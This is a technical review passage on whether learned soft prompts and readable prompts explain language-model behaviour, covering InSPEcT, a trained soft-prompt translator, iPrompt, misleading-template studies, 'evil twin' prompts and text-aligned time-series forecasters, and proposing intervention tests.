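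InSPEcT may be most useful for finding shortcuts. In the SNLI dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Because of how people wrote the sentences, some words predict the answer. For example, "outside" is more common in sentences that follow from the first. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on SNLI and changed the second prompt to ask which features the task uses for each label. The predictive words appeared in the output more often than with untrained soft prompts, while common words and randomly chosen words appeared slightly less often.

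They then checked whether the model relied on these words by measuring how much it over-predicted the matching class on examples containing them. If 65% of the examples containing "outside" belong to the matching class and the model assigns 70% of them to it, its bias is five percentage points. The bias was positive on average when a description contained giveaway words and about zero when it did not (p ≈ $3\times10^{-11}$).

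This comparison pools versions of the prompts saved at different stages of training. The giveaway words and the bias could both increase during training, so the link may be weaker evidence about any one prompt than the p-value suggests. Ramati and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation. They suggest editing a description, turning it back into vectors and checking whether performance changes.

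The method also depends heavily on which two layers the researcher chooses. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) tried all 1,024 pairs of layers on Llama 3.1 8B and found that most produced nonsense. They picked the best pair by comparing the output with known task descriptions, which someone with an unfamiliar prompt would not have. When they chose the layers on one set of artificial classification tasks and used them on others, InSPEcT found none of the correct labels.

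Whether a model can put a soft prompt into words can also depend on the data around the prompt. In a small experiment, *Your Model Already Knows* uses four prompts of ten vectors each to make a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model add or multiply whole numbers. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol. When the researchers asked the model about a prompt by itself, it produced fragments of Hebrew and Greek. When they put numbers after the prompt, as in training, the model could often name the operation, for example with "Multiply 53 by 93." But it often described the task of adding single digits as continuing a sequence, even though it got 96% of the sums right with that prompt.

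### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA to translate soft prompts. It takes the 20 vectors of a soft prompt and writes a description. The translator has to learn from many soft prompts with known tasks, so they built two collections of tasks and trained a soft prompt for each task. The first collection has 5,500 artificial classification tasks, each with five related labels such as music, films, books, art and software. The second has 635 more varied tasks with written instructions, 96 of them reserved for testing.

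The translator named 80% of the labels on classification tasks it was not trained on. For the five tasks from *Prompt Waywardness*, it named every label on four and 83% of the labels on TREC. InSPEcT, using the best layers for each task, named every label on three of the five.

The translator may be partly guessing. For a task with the labels drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar, it produced all five but also harp, cello and banjo. Labels in the artificial tasks are always related, so getting a few makes the others easier to guess, and the 80% may overstate how much information the translator gets from the vectors.

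The translator also gave good descriptions of some soft prompts that performed badly. One prompt was only 41% accurate at telling apart pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow, but the translator named all five. Kongsomjit and colleagues see this as evidence against the link that Ramati and colleagues found between accuracy and good descriptions. They suggest that a soft prompt may contain the right instructions even if the model cannot carry them out. But the translator could also have guessed some labels from related ones, and labels this close in meaning are hard to tell apart with any prompt.

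For the more varied tasks, they tested whether a translation works as a prompt. They sampled ten translations of each soft prompt, kept the one that did best on the training examples, and gave it to the original model with new examples. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that the model's answer and the correct answer share in the same order. The soft prompts averaged about 0.7 and the translations 0.22, so the translations retained about 32% of the soft prompts' performance. InSPEcT's descriptions retained 13%. The translations did no worse with a different model, GPT-4o-mini, so they work as ordinary language.

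### The missing 68%

The true task descriptions, which the translator learned to imitate, scored only 0.236 on the training tasks, about a third of the soft prompts' score. The translator's own descriptions also reached about a third. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that even a perfect description of the task would leave most of the gap between the translations and the soft prompts. The translator's result therefore doesn't show that only a third of a soft prompt can be put into words.

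The form of the answers could account for much of it. If the correct answer is the single word "plausible" and the model writes a ten-word sentence that contains it, only a tenth of the model's words match, and the usual form of ROUGE-L gives about 0.18. Training a soft prompt on the 450 examples can make the model answer in one word. Kongsomjit and colleagues did not separate errors of form from wrong answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

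Some of the loss comes from bad translations. About 16% of the translations did worse than a generic prompt that asks for the model's best prediction. Kongsomjit and colleagues also point out that a soft prompt may encode how to solve a task, such as which features to look for. The translator could not learn to describe how to solve a task, because its training descriptions only state what the task is.

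The 32% is also a share of the total score, and the generic prompt scores above zero. If the generic prompt does about as well as InSPEcT's descriptions, the translations recover only about a fifth of the soft prompts' improvement over it.

Some behaviour may be hard to produce with any instruction. Zhang and colleagues measured how far a frozen model's next-token predictions were from those of a version trained by reinforcement learning. A soft prompt for mathematics closed 86.8% of this gap. It made "But" and "Check" more likely and "So" and "Thus" less likely, so the model more often questioned a result before moving on. A written instruction to question and check every intermediate result closed only 2.1% of the gap, hardly more than an instruction to read the problem carefully, which closed 1.1%.

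Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt does not learn "a message that can be put into words", but three written instructions are too few to establish this. The measure also counts small differences in wording, and this analysis did not compare how many problems the model solved with each prompt. Even so, the experiment shows that an accurate description of a soft prompt can fail to replace it. "It makes the model check its intermediate results" seems a fair account of what the soft prompt does, but instructing the model to do this had almost no effect.

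One reason may be that a soft prompt can affect different parts of an answer differently, which a single sentence may not capture. When Zhang and colleagues let only the answer's tokens attend to the soft prompt, the model kept 80% of the improvement. When they also gave every answer token the same average information from the soft prompt in one early layer, it kept 28%. Petrov and colleagues found much less variation in the prefixes they examined, so this may not be true of soft prompts in general.

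### Why a plausible description needs a test

The translator's mistakes can look as convincing as its successes, so someone who did not know the tasks could not tell from the wording which parts to believe. For SST-5, the version trained on varied tasks wrote instructions for sorting sentences into "INVITATION", "RETWEET" and "INFO", although the real task is to grade film reviews. For Subj, it named both labels correctly but described the texts as Amazon food reviews, although they are about films.

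Using the description as a prompt is a simple behavioural test, but a description can score well for reasons other than capturing what the soft prompt learned. In *Your Model Already Knows*, a vision-language model described the objects in training images with a soft prompt in place, then condensed these descriptions into one written instruction. Used without the soft prompt, the instruction scored 12.5 on average over 20 datasets, compared with 10.8 for just naming the object classes and 14.7 for the soft prompts themselves. Repeating the procedure with no soft prompt at any stage produced an instruction that scored 12.2, so most of the improvement over class names came from having the model describe the images.

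A stronger test would check a specific prediction. If, according to a description, a soft prompt relies on the word "outside", removing that word from the inputs should change the answers. Disguised prompts like those of Khashabi and colleagues would also be a good test, because a sound method should produce a description of the film-review task, not the C++ code. Neither Ramati and colleagues nor Kongsomjit and colleagues report trying this.

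### Prompts learned for time series and graphs

The experiments on waywardness, readable prompts, InSPEcT and the translator all used text tasks. No one appears to have published an attempt to apply any of these methods to soft prompts learned for time series. *TEST* (2023) trains a soft prompt for each time series task. *S2IP-LLM* (2024) derives a set of vectors from word embeddings and places those most similar to the series in front of it. A translation of even these word-derived vectors may not mean much, since time series, as the paper notes, lack human semantics. A review, *Large language models in medical time series analysis* (2026), describes learned prompts as unreadable and their contributions as hard to analyse.

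The closest attempt comes from Sun and colleagues, who translated the data rather than a learned prompt by matching Time-LLM's patches with word tokens. With BERT as the language model, the patches matched with "like" typically fell and then rose, with little variation. With GPT-2, two of the four patches matched with "Mania" fell outside the group's usual range. Even a consistent match explains little, because nothing about the word "like" suggests a fall followed by a rise.

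Di Francesco and colleagues used a probe to match graph tokens with candidate graphs. The probe tests what a token contains but does not translate it into words.

Researchers could run InSPEcT on a soft prompt from a forecasting system, but the result might be hard to interpret. Such systems often also train input and output layers, and the soft prompt may work only with those layers. The arithmetic experiment suggests that the model should at least have a series in its input when it describes the prompt.

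The description would also have to be specific. "Predict the next 96 values" applies to every soft prompt trained for that task, so it explains nothing about any particular one. "Repeat yesterday's pattern" would be more useful, because researchers could test it by changing yesterday's readings and checking whether the forecast changes in the same way.

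## Does a readable prompt explain the model's behaviour?

A text prompt, unlike a soft prompt, can be read without translation, so readers may treat a text prompt that works as an explanation of what the model does. That explanation could describe a pattern in the data, the task the model performs, or the computation that produces its answer.

Suppose each example in a dataset has two numbers and an output, such as 2 and 5 giving 7, and the prompt is "Add the inputs". The prompt describes the data correctly if every output is the sum of its inputs, which anyone can check without a model. It describes the task correctly if the model adds whatever numbers it receives. It doesn't describe the computation, because it leaves out how the model gets from 2 and 5 to 7, for example by recalling a memorised sum or by working digit by digit.

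A model can score well with a prompt without doing what the prompt says. If the only example is 2 and 2 giving 4, a model that multiplies will score 100% with the prompt "Add the inputs", because 2 × 2 is also 4. Even if a model reliably adds new numbers, it could be computing the sums in any of several ways, and the prompt doesn't show which.

### Finding a prompt that describes the data

The best case for readable prompts as explanations concerns patterns in data. Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *iPrompt*, search for a text $s^{*}$ that helps a frozen language model predict a dataset:

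$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{s\in F}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P\bigl(T_i(s)\bigr)$$

Here $T_i(s)$ is a single text that combines the prompt $s$ with the dataset's $i$-th input and output, $P$ is the probability the model assigns to that text, and $F$ is the set of fluent prompts. The model first generates candidate prompts from some examples. A program keeps the highest-scoring prompts, cuts each off at a random point and has the model generate new endings. The cycle repeats until the scores stop improving.

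They tested the method with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on datasets with known descriptions. AutoPrompt, an older method, searches for effective tokens without making them fluent. The table shows how often the top prompt was correct:

| Datasets | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | Model's proposals without a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and number properties | 60% | 13% | 3% |
| Language tasks, first collection | 37% | 7% | 1% |
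| Language tasks, second collection | 28% | 8% | 1% |

A prompt counted as correct if it contained a keyword, so "Create a function named 'sum" passed for addition. The search also assumes that the right description gives the best predictions. That assumption held for GPT-J and GPT-3 on four number tasks, but not for smaller models. If a model cannot do a task even with the correct prompt, the search is unlikely to find that prompt, so a failed search does not mean the data lack a pattern.

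In a more realistic test, the method searched for the difference between toxic and non-toxic chemical compounds, given only their names and the answers "Yes" and "No". The top prompt mentioned toxicity in 67% of runs, but never when the model generated its proposals without the compounds or answers. A stricter control would keep the compounds and shuffle the answers, because the model might propose "toxic" for any list of chemicals with yes/no labels.

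A prompt can also be fluent and effective without describing anything. A search for prompts to judge the sentiment of financial news found "The result was due to:", among others. On this dataset, the prompts from the search averaged 79.3% accuracy with GPT-J, compared with 27.0% for prompts written by people. Someone looking for an explanation of the data would still learn more from the human-written prompts.

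Worked examples can make the wording matter even less. When Singh and colleagues included worked examples while scoring the candidate prompts, the search got much worse at finding correct descriptions of the number tasks. Its score fell from 0.557 to 0.071, on a scale where 1 means the top prompt is correct and 0.5 means the first correct prompt comes second. The examples already showed the model what to do, so the right description had little advantage over a wrong one.

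### Learning the task from a wrong instruction

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) used more than 30 handwritten templates to study whether a readable prompt describes the task that a model performs. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A good template asked whether we are justified in saying that the second sentence is true. A misleading one asked whether the text was sports news, and an irrelevant one contained a warning that boiling bonito flakes too long makes the stock too strong.

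They trained most of the models on up to 256 examples and gave GPT-3 its examples in the prompt. Irrelevant templates worked about as well as good ones for every model. Misleading templates gave mixed results, and most models did worse with no template. The finding on irrelevant templates resembles the forecasting results in which random text did as well as a designed prompt.

The answer words mattered much more than the template. After 32 examples, the ALBERT model did 22.2 percentage points better when "yes" meant that the second sentence follows than when "no" meant that. Models often learned faster from a misleading question answered with "yes" or "no" than from a good question answered with "cat" or "dog". They were therefore sensitive to some words in the prompt, but a reader could not reliably tell which ones from the instruction.

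One result does not depend on examples. T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% both with a good instruction and when asked "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. Someone who saw only that prompt and the high score would have wrongly concluded that T0++ was judging grammar. On average, though, T0++ did better with good instructions than with the other kinds.

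Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* that people, like the models, ignore irrelevant instructions and do the underlying task well. When the instructions were misleading, people followed them and the models did not. Only the results with misleading prompts are therefore good evidence that these models treated instructions differently from people.

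### How much of this is still true?

Newer models follow unusual instructions much better, at least once they are large enough. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3.5 with instructions that conflict with a familiar task. The models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum.

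The main measure considers only questions that a model answers correctly under the normal instruction. It is the share of these that still get the normal answer when the instruction changes, so lower is better:

| Multiple-choice questions | 0.8 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (RACE-Middle) | 95.7% | 4.2% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 79.8% | 0.5% |
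| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 70.6% | 1.4% |

Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the smallest model clearly favoured the correct answer. The largest model almost always followed its instructions, so they were a good description of the task, although the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

Improvement with model size was less consistent in arithmetic. On one set of problems, the 27B model failed to follow the instruction to double the answer more often than the 9B model did, although it solved 97.0% of the problems under the normal instruction. The measure is also looser for arithmetic, because it counts any wrong number as following the instruction.

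Instruction-tuned models also remain somewhat sensitive to the form of a prompt. When *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) changed only the style of the labels on multiple-choice options, which is irrelevant to the questions, the models' accuracy fell significantly.

The broad claim that language models ignore the meaning of instructions is therefore out of date for capable models given a direct request. But many of Webson and Pavlick's results come from models whose weights were trained on examples, and the newer tests do not repeat that experiment. A forecaster like Time-LLM is closer to those trained models. Its input and output layers are trained on thousands of windows while the instruction stays the same, so they can learn the task whatever the instruction means.

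### Different words, nearly the same behaviour

Even when a readable prompt does control a model, an unreadable one may have much the same effect. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took a prompt $p^*$, sampled 100 answers to it and searched for another prompt $p$ that made those answers likely. They compared the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$d_{KL}(p^*\|p)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\left[\log P(d\mid p^*)-\log P(d\mid p)\right]$$

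Here $P(d\mid p)$ is the probability of answer $d$ after prompt $p$, and the divergence is zero only if both prompts give the same distribution of answers. For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string beginning "Produ bundcules", with a divergence of 4.4. Given the 100 answers, GPT-4 generated the prompt "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3.

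The best version of the search beat GPT-4's suggestion on 92 of 100 prompts, which is unsurprising because it started from that suggestion and directly optimised the measure used in the comparison. When the search started from arbitrary tokens, it won only 54% of the time. The measure also penalises small differences in wording, which may be why a sensible paraphrase scores so badly.

The search used the open model Vicuna to find the strings, but they often worked on other models too. GPT-4, as judge, gave the top rating to 75 of 100 answers from Gemini Pro and 62 from GPT-4 itself, but only 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. Penalising strings that were not fluent did not bring them closer to the original prompts.

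These strings are partly readable. The one for "Name two ways to aerate soil" still contains "aerate soil". In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) deleted and replaced tokens to find out which parts of such strings matter. They built ten-token prompts that made the model Pythia-6.9B produce a chosen continuation, and could delete about 20% of the tokens without changing that continuation. The last token was almost impossible to replace and often led naturally into the continuation. Among the rest, some tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes, while others could be replaced only by a few words, usually with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

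The four researchers could see the continuation when they marked the tokens that looked important to them. The marked tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. People can therefore partly read such a prompt once they know what it does, but the evidence about which tokens mattered came from the substitutions.

Later models can also extract meaning from garbled text. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for strings that two small models could translate back into normal sentences. GPT-4o, which was not used in the search, answered 88% of questions about such strings correctly, compared with 98% for the normal text. On simple maths problems, its accuracy fell from 95% with normal text to 53% with the garbled versions.

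These results show that several prompts can make a model do nearly the same thing, though a person may understand only one of them. A prompt that works well is therefore not a unique description of the model's behaviour.

### From the task to the computation

Learned prompts can help researchers study a model's inner workings, although in this case the prompt is a tool and its content is not the explanation. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, trained prefixes that make GPT-2 label words and phrases in a sentence. Readable instructions had worked poorly in their early tests. They compared the prefixes with an ordinary probe and repeated both with random weights in GPT-2:

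| Property | Prefix, GPT-2 | Prefix, random weights | Probe, GPT-2 | Probe, random weights | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.3% | 13.1% | 94.0% | 47.9% | 12.6% |
| Type of named entity | 93.8% | 15.9% | 88.4% | 35.9% | 15.9% |
| Semantic role | 85.5% | 33.4% | 84.1% | 53.1% | 33.4% |

The prefix works only if the model is pretrained, whereas the probe achieves some accuracy even with random weights. This suggests that the prefix draws on something GPT-2 learned from text. However, a prefix could also teach GPT-2 arbitrary labels. When the researchers assigned each word a random part of speech, the prefix still reached 74.5% accuracy. GPT-2 could not have learned these labels in pretraining, so high accuracy alone does not prove that it had already learned a property.

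To test whether GPT-2 uses these properties, Li and colleagues removed the 96 of its 144 attention heads that mattered most for each one and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. Its prediction loss rose by 4.22 when they removed the heads for named entities and by 3.79 when they removed those for parts of speech, even though parts of speech had been slightly easier to extract. So how easily a property can be extracted is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it.

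Removing 96 random heads raised the loss by 3.52, so most of the damage came from losing so much of the network. The heads may also have functions other than handling the property in question. Still, this experiment intervenes in the computation, unlike reading a prompt or measuring its accuracy.

The methods also gave different results for where GPT-2 handles each property. Of the five properties tested, parts of speech had the earliest average layer under the ordinary probe and the latest under the prefix method. An account of the computation based on only one of these methods could easily be wrong.

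### Words inside a forecaster

Some forecasting systems use words meant to make their predictions interpretable. *Enhancing Time Series Forecasting via Multi-Level Text Alignment with LLMs* (Zhao, Chen and Sun, 2025) splits a series into a trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and a remainder. The patches of the trend attend to twelve chosen words, including "increase", "decrease", "stable" and "volatile". The other two parts attend to learned text prototypes, as in Time-LLM. Six frozen layers of GPT-2 then process the results.

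Their evidence for interpretability is a case study of attention on ETTm1, the transformer dataset. With a list of synonyms, rising patches attended most to words such as "rise", "climb" and "grow". With unrelated words, no word stood out. They also measured the squared error of several versions, training some on only a tenth of the data:

| Version | All data, 96 steps | All data, 192 steps | A tenth of the data, 96 steps | A tenth of the data, 192 steps |
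|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen words | 0.117 | 0.198 | 0.360 | 0.429 |
| Synonyms | 0.119 | 0.202 | 0.366 | 0.434 |
| Unrelated words | 0.134 | 0.214 | 0.424 | 0.464 |
| Only the trend aligned with text | 0.184 | 0.283 | 0.476 | 0.578 |
| Only the seasonal pattern aligned | 0.127 | 0.212 | 0.367 | 0.432 |
| No alignment | 0.262 | 0.347 | 0.571 | 0.583 |

Synonyms do almost as well as the chosen words, while unrelated words raise the error by 8% to 18%. This is some evidence that the words' meaning helps, whereas in the Time-LLM experiment random embeddings matched real ones. But unrelated words still provide 70% to 89% of the improvement over no alignment. The readable part also contributes less than the seasonal part, whose prototypes Zhao and colleagues describe as hard to visualise.

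The low errors need checking, because other systems in the tests described earlier had errors of about 0.27 to 0.31 on this dataset at 96 steps. Each trend value is an average centred on a reading, so it includes later readings. Future values could therefore have leaked into the input if the averaging happened before the series was split into past and future.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MAP4TS*, give GPT-2 four written prompts and fine-tune it with LoRA. The prompts describe the dataset, recent local patterns, summary statistics, and methods for finding dependence over time. The last of these, the "temporal" prompt, contains general definitions of autocorrelation and Fourier analysis but no results for the series. These are the squared errors 96 steps ahead, for a single variable from each dataset:

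| Dataset | No prompt | Temporal prompt only | All four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.0974 | 0.0920 | 0.0922 |
| ETTh2 | 0.2394 | 0.2331 | 0.2338 |
| Electricity | 0.2799 | 0.2312 | 0.2308 |
| Traffic | 0.1631 | 0.1676 | 0.1602 |
| Environment | 0.2545 | 0.2532 | 0.2531 |

Textbook definitions do about as well as all four prompts together on every dataset except Traffic. Adding the actual autocorrelations and frequencies to the temporal prompt made the forecasts slightly worse on five of the six datasets tested. The model therefore seems to benefit from having a prompt without needing the facts the prompt could supply. A comparison with random text of the same length would also be useful.

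Lee and colleagues write that their method lets language models "reason more transparently". They support this partly with attention maps, in which the prompts that receive the most attention are roughly those that help most on each dataset. But to make the maps, they replaced the attention layer that joins the prompts and the series with a 12-layer transformer, so the maps do not show how the original system works.

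### Testing the words on one forecast

Lower error and plausible attention maps are not enough to show that a forecaster's words explain its predictions. The words need to predict what happens when someone changes them. Suppose Zhao and colleagues' system is forecasting a rising series, and the last patch of the trend attends mostly to "increase". Suppose also that the written prompt describes the trend as "upward", as Time-LLM's would. The following edits leave the series and the trained weights alone:

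| Edit | What the forecast should do if the words explain it |
|---|---|
| Give all the patch's attention to "increase" | Stay nearly the same |
| Move that attention to "decrease" | Fall, and fall further as more attention moves |
| Add "climb", which was not in training, and move the attention there | Stay nearly the same |
| Add "sink", which was not in training, and move the attention there | Fall |
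| Remove a word that the patch hardly attends to | Stay nearly the same |
| Change "upward" to "downward" in the written prompt | Fall |
| Replace "upward" with random words | Change less than with "downward", in no consistent direction |
| Describe the transformer readings as share prices | Show a weaker daily cycle |

For a falling series, the edits that reverse the direction should raise the forecast instead. All of these predictions would need to hold on many series, since a single forecast could move the right way by chance.

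The first edit tests whether the attention map is a fair summary. In this design, GPT-2 receives information about a trend patch only through the patch's attention weights. Even when the map highlights "increase", small differences in the other weights could encode the size of the rise. If the forecast changes a lot when only "increase" remains, the highlighted word is an incomplete summary.

Moving the attention also differs from swapping "increase" and "decrease" in the word list. A swap would change nothing, because each word would keep its own key and value, and attention does not depend on the order of the keys.

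The new words are the most demanding part of the test. Training could turn any twelve words into an arbitrary code, with "teapot" for a rise and "violin" for a fall. Moving attention from "teapot" to "violin" would then lower the forecast, though neither word has anything to do with rising or falling. If "climb" and "sink" work when they weren't in the training list, the system must be using something their embeddings share with those of the original words.

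Neither forecasting paper reports edits like these. Zhao and colleagues changed the words, but they measured the error, which cannot show whether a forecast moved in the direction a word implies.

If the system passed every test, its words would describe what the patches and the prompt contribute to the forecast, but we still wouldn't know how GPT-2 turns those contributions into a forecast. To find out, researchers could record GPT-2's activations for a falling series, insert them one layer at a time while it processes a rising one, and see which layers make the forecast turn down. They should also check whether the language model is needed, because Time-LLM often forecast better without it.
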